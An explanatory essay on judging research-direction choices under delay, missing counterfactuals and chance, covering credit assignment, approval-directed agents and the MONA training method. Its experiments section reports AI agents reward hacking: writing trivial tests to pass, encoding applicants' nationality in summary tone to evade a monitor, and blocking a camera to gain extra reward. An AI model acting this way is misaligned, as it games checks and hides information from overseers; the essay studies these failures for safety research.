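# Supervising choices of research direction when results come late and the alternatives are never tried

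## What makes a choice of research direction hard to judge

Supervising research means deciding which lines of enquiry deserve time and money, and judging whether those decisions were good. Funding agencies do this with grant applications, and laboratory heads do it with their teams' projects. People now also do it with AI agents that run experiments and propose the next one. The *overseer* is the person or team that does the judging, or a system that assists them. The *agent* is the human or AI that proposes or carries out the work. A *research direction* is a line of work that the agent chooses over others, and that takes time and money before anyone knows its value.

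Suppose an overseer can fund one of two directions. Direction A has a 10% chance of a result worth 100, and direction B has a 60% chance of a result worth 10. Either yields nothing if it fails. On average A yields 0.10 × 100 = 10 and B yields 0.60 × 10 = 6, so A is the better bet. If the overseer could run both once, A would come out ahead only when it succeeded, which is 10% of the time. B would come out ahead when A failed and B succeeded, which is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. In the remaining 36% of cases, both would yield nothing. An overseer who judged the choice of A by this one comparison would call it wrong more than five times as often as right.

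Real overseers are worse off than that. The result of A may take years to arrive, nobody runs B once A has the money, and A's result depends mostly on chance. Delay, the missing alternative and chance are separate obstacles, and solving one can leave the others in place. An overseer who waits for A's result still never learns what B would have produced, and one who runs B as well is still left with the 54%.

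A choice of research direction can look simple. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tests language models for research taste, meaning skill at telling promising directions from poor ones before anyone tries them. The prompt gives the model a research goal, the hypotheses a project has already tested with the key result of each, and two options for what to do next. The model reasons step by step and then answers A or B. A supervisor in a weekly meeting often has little more information than this, and needs some way to tell whether the choice was good.

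### Delay and credit assignment

Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, built an AI research agent in which one component only decides what to investigate next. It writes a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success, and a separate component carries it out, sometimes over many experiments and revisions. They separated the two partly because the value of a decision about what to investigate may become clear only several investigations later, and the immediate result can be misleading. A failed experiment can make later progress possible by ruling out a wrong hypothesis, while a quick improvement can lead to a dead end. An overseer who scored each investigation as soon as it finished would therefore penalize the useful failure and reward the improvement that led nowhere.

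For some work, results come too late to be useful as feedback. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued in 2022 that outcome data for decades-long forecasts, government policy and AI alignment research range from expensive to impossible to collect. Data on outcomes within thirty minutes are plentiful by comparison.

Even if the overseer waits and the project succeeds, the success will have followed dozens of decisions, some good, some harmless, and some bad but offset by luck. Working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result is called *credit assignment*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic statement of the problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a definite win or loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lead to that result. Minsky asked whether, if a million decisions went into a win, each should get a millionth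 of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines built on that assumption were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's program, which tried to learn to write other programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success strengthened the individual instructions that had been present. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance. Minsky's explanation was that an instruction contributes only as part of a group that works together. Research decisions are often similar. For example, a new instrument may be useless except with the question that somebody else chose two years earlier.

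He proposed defining success more locally and giving credit for each subgoal reached. That suits problems where reaching a subgoal is good evidence of progress. In research, the local signs of progress are the ones Samanta and colleagues warn about. Modern credit assignment methods forecast how much value is still to come at each decision, which reduces this difficulty but does not remove it.

### The missing counterfactual

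A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the overseer had chosen another option. Nobody observes it, even when results arrive quickly.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put the point in a form that statisticians still use. For a unit u, such as a pupil, a plot of land or a piece of equipment, and two treatments, t and c, Y(u, t) is the result if u receives t, and Y(u, c) is the result if u receives c. The effect of t relative to c is the difference, Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Nobody can observe both results on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a nine-year-old spends the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and the test in June gives a score only for the programme the child took. In research supervision, u is the project on the day of the decision, t is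 direction A and c is direction B, and the overseer would like to know the difference between their results.

Holland described two ways around this problem, both resting on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to treat the same unit at different times as interchangeable. When someone flicks a switch and a lamp comes on, they compare the room with the same room a second earlier, which is reasonable unless the lamp was already flickering. Research projects rarely allow this comparison. After a year on direction A, the team has learned things and spent money, and its rivals have published, so a year on direction B now would differ from the year on B that the team gave up. The other way is statistical, and involves giving some units one treatment and other units the alternative, then estimating the average difference. An overseer with many comparable choices to make could do this,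 but the result would compare directions like A with directions like B, and would not show whether A was the right choice in this case.

Even a long track record can't always make up for not seeing how the alternatives would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives a small example. In every round, a decision-maker picks either a safe project, which always yields 2, or a risky one, which yields 3 or 1. An adviser also says which project they prefer. The risky project is the better choice on average whenever its chance of yielding 3 is above one half. An outside observer sees both people's choices, but sees only what the decision-maker's chosen project yielded. In one possible world the adviser knows more, and in the other the decision-maker does. The last two columns give the chance that the risky project would yield 3, given everything the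 better-informed person knows.

| Decision-maker picks | Adviser prefers | Share of rounds | Payoff the observer sees | Chance of 3 if the adviser knows more | Chance of 3 if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/3 | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 1/3 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 1/3 | 3 in four rounds out of five, otherwise 1 | 80% | 80% |

The important rounds are the disagreements, in the middle row. If the adviser knows more, the risky project is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 in those rounds, and the decision-maker loses 0.6 each time by playing safe. If the decision-maker knows more, the risky project is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and playing safe is correct. But the first four columns are identical in both cases, so the observer could not tell them apart even after a million rounds. If the observer could also see the rejected project's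 payoffs, comparing the averages would settle the question.

The example assumes that both people act on what they believe and that the observer sees only their choices. If they also stated their reasons or probabilities, the observer would have more evidence, and some proposals for supervising research depend on having it.

### How many trials it takes

Chance remains an obstacle even for an overseer who can wait for results and can run both kinds of direction. The case for A depends on its 10% chance of success. A is worth more than B only if that chance is above 6%, because 0.06 × 100 = 6. If the true chance is 5%, A is worth 5 and the overseer should have funded B, so choosing well can depend on telling a 10% chance from a 5% one.

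The usual approximation for the number of trials needed to tell two success rates p and q apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where n is the number of trials of each kind. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference when it exists. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05 the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the divisor is 0.0025, so n comes to about 430. That is 430 directions of each kind, or 860 altogether. A laboratory that started ten of each every year would need 43 years, plus however long the last ones took to pay off.

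Large differences take far fewer trials to detect, and this can make matters worse. By the same formula, about ten trials of each direction are enough to show that B, at 60%, succeeds more often than A, at 10%. But A is still the better direction, so an overseer who counts successes will quickly learn, with good statistical support, to prefer the worse one.

Adding up value instead of counting successes measures the right thing, but it takes many trials to show which direction is better, because A's total depends on rare successes. After ten trials of each, B is still ahead 35% of the time, nearly always because A has not succeeded once. That figure only falls to 33% after twenty trials, because by then B has usually accumulated more than a single success for A is worth. Even after a hundred trials of each, B leads about 9% of the time. These estimates are also optimistic, since they assume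 that the trials are independent and alike, and that people recognise a result worth 100 when they see one.

### When the question is what to try next

One way to handle a judgement that is too hard to make all at once is to split it up. *Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by breaking it into small questions that people or machines can answer and check separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of its own, and so on down. The question is how much this tree of workers could do that one person could not.

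Long multiplication is easy to split into smaller problems because the rules of arithmetic determine what they are. When a disease has resisted treatment for decades, nobody knows which smaller question to ask. The natural move is to make the choice of approach a separate question. One worker is asked "What approach should we take to this problem?" and another is asked "What is the result of taking that approach?" The search for a direction is now a single question, and somebody must judge the answer before committing the rest of the budget.

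This does little harm when the final answer is easy to check, because the workers in a big enough tree can try every approach they come up with and keep whichever one yields a valid proof. When the final answer is slow or hard to check, the worker who receives "try A" is in the same position as the overseer with one grant to give. Workers can go up a level and ask how to choose between approaches, which may well improve the reasoning, but somebody still has to accept an answer about what will turn out to be useful. Such judgement also draws on experience. A student who solves a hard exercise halfway through a textbook draws on weeks of easier ones. A relay of people with fifteen minutes each would have to write down what the student learned in those weeks, and it is unclear how they would do it.

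In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute define a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* as one with no clear test of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They count steering a body of research as such a task because somebody has to assess whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They expect this steering to become a large part of what people do as AI agents take over more of the research, and compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body.

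"Systematically flawed" is a stronger charge than "noisy", because averaging over more reviewers does not remove an error they all share. Bowkis and colleagues offer largely historical evidence for it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905. Cases like this show that a whole field can misjudge a direction, but not how often that happens. Physics recovered because its hypotheses were easy to test. The worry is greatest where later work cannot correct the mistake in time.

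### Judging by results or by reasons

An overseer can give feedback on what an action led to (*outcome-based supervision*) or on the steps and reasons behind it, whatever the result (*process-based supervision*). Before the James Webb Space Telescope had unfolded, astronomers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by. Ought, which favours process-based supervision, also describes a business adviser that one could train either way. An adviser trained on returns comes to recommend what looks good in hindsight, while one trained by a supervisor who examines each proposal beforehand, with help from AI tools, comes to recommend what looks good in foresight. The two methods can also be mixed, for example by having the supervisor draw up a shortlist and leave the final pick to a statistical predictor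 of long-term results.

For the two directions described at the start, an outcome-based overseer who rewards whichever did better in one trial of each will reward B 54% of the time. If the reward is proportional to the value produced, average rewards will correctly favor A, 10 to 6, but only over many trials. A process-based overseer can approve A on the first day by reading the proposal and multiplying A's chance of success by the value of success. That approval is correct only if the chance is really 10% and not 5%, and the proposal alone may not be enough to establish that.

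People who have thought about supervising such choices hold four different views. Some want the overseer to approve or reject a choice based on the reasons for it, before any results are in. The agent's feedback is then this *approval*, an estimate of how much the action helps in the long run. Others would reward eventual results and focus on tracing them back to the decisions that produced them. A third group wants forecasts for every option, including those the overseer rejects. They would score the forecasts for accuracy and make some choices at random, so that options that would otherwise have been rejected are sometimes tried. A fourth group thinks that none of these methods lets an overseer meaningfully review most of research strategy.

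## Approving a choice for its reasons before results are known

An overseer who cannot wait for results can still judge which option looks best, and can train the agent on that judgement. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building AI systems this way and called them *approval-directed agents*. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

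This design limits the agent, Arthur, to decisions no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh, the person who rates its actions, could make, because Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they are not. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the design to fail less severely. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal will work against its owners and has a reason to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh can notice and start rating properly.

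Hugh's rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has the highest expected rating, because it is the best action 99% of the time. To keep Arthur from driving, Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a collapse would be.

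The same problem arises with the two research directions described earlier, A (a 10% chance of a result worth 100) and B (a 60% chance of a result worth 10). An agent that thinks its overseer already knows how both would turn out will propose B if the overseer gives a rating of 1 to whichever direction does better, and A if the overseer rates each direction by the value of its result.

### Why the overseer has to do the forecasting

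Christiano's later argument about long time horizons applies most directly to research. Someone who cares only about human happiness might still want an AI to advance basic science, because the science may one day improve cancer treatment. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. In principle, a system trained this way could discover the link between basic science and happiness by itself. But nobody can train a system on consequences 40 years away, because the feedback on each action would take 40 years to arrive. Christiano saw no alternative to a reward that includes the overseer's own expectations about the long run. The overseer then has to predict an action's consequences and judge how good they would be.

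People make such estimates badly. Christiano gave the example of an overseer who wants to know how much a cup of coffee improves Alice's life. The overseer estimates how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and subtracts the estimate for if she doesn't. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. He suggested asking the overseer instead for a comparison, C(a, a′), which is how much better action a is than action a′ in the circumstances. Swapping the actions flips the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Two agents can then compete, with one proposing a and receiving C(a, a′) and the other proposing a′ and receiving C(a′, a). Once neither can gain by changing its proposal, neither is proposing anything clearly worse than an alternative it could have thought of.

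Comparing two directions side by side can help an overseer choose the better one. Suppose A is really worth 10 and B is worth 6, and the overseer's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. An overseer who scores them on separate occasions will rank B above A 44% of the time. But much of the error may concern things the two directions share, such as how much their field matters, and this part cancels when the overseer considers them together. If the error specific to each direction has a standard deviation of only 5, a direct comparison will favour B 29% of the time.

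The overseer may also want to see some early results before comparing. Christiano allowed this, but pointed out that in many settings people can carry out only one of the two actions and must guess about the other, which adds noise to C. Suppose a year's pilot would cut the error peculiar to a direction from 5 to 1. Piloting both A and B would reduce wrong comparisons from 29% to well under 1%. Piloting only A would reduce them to 22%, because the overseer must still guess about B. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning has to handle this kind of noise anyway. But it does so by averaging over many decisions, and a laboratory that picks one direction a year has few to average.

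### Tasks that yield no outcome data

In 2022, Ought turned these ideas into a general case for process-based supervision. Its first argument was that this kind of supervision still works where nobody can collect outcome data. Ought also gave theoretical research as an example. People already trust some conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. Archaeologists can't check their dates for the first stone tools against a known answer, but they trust those dates because they can work out the age of the surrounding sediment from traces of the Earth's past magnetic field in iron-bearing minerals.

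Ought's second argument was about gaming. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so people reward measurable stand-ins, which cannot fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. As AI systems become more capable, more effort goes into scoring well on the stand-ins. Ought expected that a system would eventually corrupt an institution or tamper with a sensor if that were the easiest way to raise the score. When an overseer approves each part of a system because of an argument that the part will do its job, there is no final score to tamper with.

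The argument about reach is persuasive for archaeology partly because scientists have tested its steps elsewhere. They know how minerals record a magnetic field, regardless of how old a particular tool is. The steps in choosing a research direction have been tested much less. A reviewer may reason that the problem is important, the method is new and the team is strong, without knowing how reliably those three facts lead to a discovery. Ought's proposal also relies on factored cognition, which helps least with deciding what to try next.

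Ought acknowledged that developers would be tempted to train the whole system on a single measure of success. Doing so can almost always improve the system's score on that measure, but its parts then no longer have meanings that people can check. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

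Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a precise training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), and tested it at Google DeepMind. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training measure in a way its designers did not want. Some reward hacks take a single action, as when a chatbot flatters the user. Others need at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later pass it. MONA aims to prevent these multi-step hacks even when the overseer cannot recognise them.

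At step i of a task, the agent is in situation sᵢ, takes action aᵢ and receives the reward r(sᵢ, aᵢ). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E means the expected value, the sum runs to the end of the task, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets gives the agent its foresight. It also gives the agent a reason to weaken a test now in order to pass it later.

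Myopic (short-sighted) training deletes that part and keeps only r(sᵢ, aᵢ). By itself this would often produce an agent that never prepares for anything, so MONA adds the overseer's approval and trains the agent to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which the overseer gives without seeing what the action led to.

Neither A nor B yields anything on the day of the decision, so rᴵ is 0 for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 would run each direction many times, pass the results back to the decision, and learn that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. Under MONA, an overseer who gives A a 10% chance of success sets rᴬ at 10 for A and 6 for B, and training favours A from the first day. An overseer who puts the chance at 5% sets rᴬ at 5 for A, and training favours B. The eventual result affects later training only if the overseer learns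 from it and changes their estimates.

Adding a third option shows MONA's advantage. Direction C is to build a new benchmark, on which the agent will later find a way to score highly without doing anything useful. Suppose the high score would earn a reward of 50, although the work is worth only 1. Once the agent had stumbled on the trick, ordinary reinforcement learning would train it to choose C. An overseer who reads the proposal and sees a modest measurement project might give it 3. MONA would then train the agent to choose A, even though the overseer never suspected a trick.

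#### What the theorem establishes

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim with a causal influence diagram, in which points represent decisions, situations and rewards, and arrows show which affect which. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. This is true exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the immediate situation, which affects the next one, and so on. Every later reward counts towards the action, so the agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the immediate situation they depend on, but nothing later.

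The theorem is about what training encourages, so an agent may still hack for other reasons. It might have learned to hack before this training began, or a step that looks good in itself might happen to set up a hack. The theorem also doesn't rule out an incentive for the agent to control approval.

If rᴬ is exactly the value that a perfect agent could still obtain after the action, MONA produces a perfect agent. If it is exactly the value that a particular expert could still obtain, MONA produces an agent that earns at least as much reward as that expert. This is because the agent picks, at every step, the option from which the expert would do best, even if the expert might not have thought of it. So a scientist who accurately judged how far they could take each proposed project could train an agent to choose at least as well as they do. But the theorem assumes the scientist already knows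 whether A's chance of success is 10% or 5%, which was the difficulty with A.

#### How far ahead to let results count

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps ahead from which a later reward can influence an earlier action. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are the two ends of a range, and Farquhar and colleagues define a variant in between, called M-step myopia. It trains the agent to maximise

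E[rᴵ(now) + γ rᴵ(1 step on) + … + γᴹ rᴵ(M steps on)] + rᴬ(the step after that)

Measured rewards count in full or nearly so up to a limit, M, after which the overseer's approval replaces them. For a research project, M might cover a pilot year. The agent would earn reward for the pilot's measured results, and the overseer would estimate the value of everything after it. The agent would then have a reason to make the pilot look good, but not to manipulate the final evaluation three years later.

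A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, though Farquhar and colleagues found no way to guarantee either. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91 because the best path over two steps turns out badly on the third.

How much work counts as one step is a separate decision. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said he would pick the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For a research task, he suggested letting the agent work for about an hour instead of a day and then judging whether it has a good approach to the problem.

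### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, each of which offered the agent a hack that took more than one step. In the two tasks with language models, both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether rewards from the second step could influence the first. Lindner told Filan that people now often use "process supervision" for training that scores individual steps but still teaches the agent to maximise their sum. The ordinary agents in these two tasks were trained this way and still hacked, so scoring each step was not enough to prevent hacking.

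**Writing tests and then code.** The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. It received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a "bad programmer" because the model was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

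After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

The reason MONA worked here is not obvious. A trivial test is still correct, so an approver who checked only correctness would give it full marks, and Filan asked why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, even though nobody had asked it to. He argued that this makes it a fair stand-in for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what they were for. The team did not run a version that rewarded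 correctness alone, but Lindner expected MONA to avoid the hack even then, because nothing in its training would push it towards trivial tests. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the easiest to write.

**Deciding on loans.** Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. In the data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Each correct decision scored 1 and each wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

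Over five seeds, MONA agents reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agents exceeded it and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English and to read the tone of the summary when deciding. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which sharply reduced the ordinary agents' performance but did not affect the MONA agents.

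The monitor had little effect on the result. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. The short horizon therefore seems to explain the result. A short horizon may not always be enough, because MONA still rewards the second step for using any clue that appears in the summary by chance. Lindner was unsure, but thought that an agent trained more intensively might exploit such clues.

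**Pushing boxes past a camera.** The third task was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers intended the task to end when a camera detected the first box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best behaviour for every optimisation horizon. They also controlled the quality of the approval by starting from the exact value of each situation to an agent that pushed in one box and stopped, then adding random noise.

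The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA itself. Better approval made the one-step agent perform the intended behaviour more consistently. When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but the researchers could still find one that gave strong performance without hacking. Agents with no approval avoided hacking better than those with very noisy approval, but needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Ten training runs of each kind with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

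A fourth task gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

These experiments provide good evidence that shortening the horizon removes a particular kind of hack, but much less evidence about whether an overseer can pick a good research direction. The language-model tasks had two steps, and the researchers could compare the agents' work with a known right answer immediately afterwards. An overseer of research would have no such answer and would need far more foresight. Lindner regretted that the team had not managed a realistic demonstration.

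### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The middle column of this table shows how each applies to research.

| Source of the approval | In choosing a research direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A professor approves a project only if they can see how they would complete it | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
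| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | A professor approves a project that a student could complete but the professor could not | Misses benefits that the overseer cannot foresee |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A funder commissions a study or opens a prediction market on the project's results | The predictor may foresee a high score and not mention that it comes from a hack |
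| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | A professor takes over after the first step and sees what comes of it | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent runs the whole project on a computer model of the experiment | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the real task and the overseer passes the reward back | A funder waits for the final result and rewards the original choice | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

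Farquhar and colleagues expect that in many cases the right form of approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, assuming that the agent carries on. They used this kind of approval in their experiments with language models, and good grant reviewers try to provide it. Letting the overseer or the agent finish the task first would bring back the delay that approval is meant to avoid, except in fields where experiments are quick or simulators are good.

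They tested what happens when results affect the reward. In the loan task, they replaced the monitor's score with the result of passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. Hacking returned, even though training was still short-sighted and the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality, because those summaries produced decisions that scored well.

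Forecast results can influence approval even when the overseer doesn't wait for the actual results. Filan, starting from an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, described the danger as an overseer who foresees the hack's high score but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who does not foresee the score will not reward the step that prepares the hack, and neither will one who foresees both the score and the method. With direction C, an overseer who foresees only the score would expect the reward of 50, write down 50 as the approval, and choose the worthless benchmark over A. Lindner agreed with this description but thought this case was less likely than the other two. He accepted that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high score. Using markets to guide decisions also raises other problems.

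Filan's other example is closer to research management. An agent might propose setting up a company, or handing the work to another person or program, to pursue some stated target. The overseer can see that the plan will probably meet the target, but cannot follow how. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves the plan because the target sounds right is still rewarding the outcome, only earlier. He had no general method for avoiding this.

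Reviewers' reliance on experience poses a similar problem. Much ordinary judgement rests on whether similar things have worked before. Christiano acknowledged that this reintroduces the risks of outcome-based training, because an apparent past success may have been an undetected failure. He also thought that overseers would lose too much by giving up this kind of reasoning. A funder who favours a laboratory for its record approves its work in advance, but bases that approval on results that somebody measured earlier.

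In practice, people would often have to train a model to give the approval, since human judgement is slow and costly. Heath tried this with the box-pushing task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), after first checking the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In those results, the agent from ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained using MONA with exact approval never hacked and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time.

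Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between them. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result shows that replacing perfect approval with a trained model is hard even on a four-by-four grid, although longer training might close much of the gap.

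### Persuasion, single steps and lost performance

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote good tests and then a program that just listed the expected answers, which the researchers discouraged with the penalty on long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch because the overseer has less to examine and the agent has had no earlier step in which to tamper with the examination. That holds only if the steps are small enough to judge, but a decision to spend five years on a research direction can be a single step.

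The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An agent that earns approval for persuasive proposals has an incentive to learn persuasion, whether or not its projects improve. Human grant applicants have the same incentive. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception over many steps, but the overseer still needs other ways to deal with a misleading proposal, such as having other AI systems help check it.

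Approval can also reduce performance, because the agent will not learn to pursue good plans whose value the overseer cannot see. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37, which at first baffled expert Go players. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can accept the design and see what happens, or refuse it, which would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

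For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and correct. They recommended it for cases where the measure of success is unreliable and nobody can be confident of noticing when an agent exploits it. Much research fits that description. Lindner was optimistic about using MONA for research because he finds it far easier to evaluate proposals than to come up with them. He often thinks a student's proposal is a great idea that he would not have had himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a much better researcher than he is. However, his confidence rests on his experience as a supervisor, and a proposal that an expert thinks is great can still fail.

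## Rewarding results and tracing them back to the choice

An overseer who rewards results can reward good choices whose value nobody foresaw, which an overseer who approves choices in advance cannot do. If a direction that every reviewer would have turned down leads to a discovery, the agent gets credit for it and becomes more likely to choose similar directions. In an experiment at Anthropic in April 2026, AI agents succeeded with many research directions that the people running it had expected to fail. The overseer still has to recognise a good result, but that is often easier than recognising a good plan.

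Rewarding results also moves work from the overseer to the learner, because the overseer scores the project's final result and a training algorithm works out which earlier choices mattered. Reinforcement learning has several methods for this, and the better ones compare a result with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. In research, the data for that estimate is hard to get.

### Forecasting the value still to come

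Training usually tries to raise the *discounted return*,

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₖ is the reward k steps after the choice, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 a year, a result worth 100 that arrives in ten years counts for only 35. A heavy discount can therefore steer an agent away from slow research before any question of credit arises.

The crudest way to use the return is to give every step equal credit, which Minsky thought inadequate in 1961. One common method for training language models runs a group of attempts at a task, then credits each step of an attempt with that attempt's reward minus the group's average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, points out that an early wrong step then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. With 100 steps and a pass-or-fail reward,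 Zhang estimates that each step's signal-to-noise ratio is roughly a hundredth of that for a single-step task.

*Temporal-difference learning* gives out credit as the project goes along. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the return it can expect from each situation s. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the credit is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the reward plus the change in the forecast. The learner then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ, so that news about later situations gradually reaches the earlier ones.

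Direction A has a 10% chance of a result worth 100, so with γ set to 1 it is worth 10 at the start. Suppose A begins with a pilot year. Half of all pilots go well and raise the chance of success to 18%, and the other half go badly and lower it to 2%. A good pilot gets a credit of 18 − 10 = 8 and a bad one gets 2 − 10 = −8, long before the final result. If the project succeeds after a good pilot, the last stage gets 100 − 18 = 82. The two credits add up to 90, which is the result minus the initial forecast.

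The learner has to estimate the 18 and the 2 from earlier results. A chess program can learn how much a position is worth by playing millions of games. A laboratory would need the final results of many projects with similar pilots, and collecting those would take years before the method could save any time.

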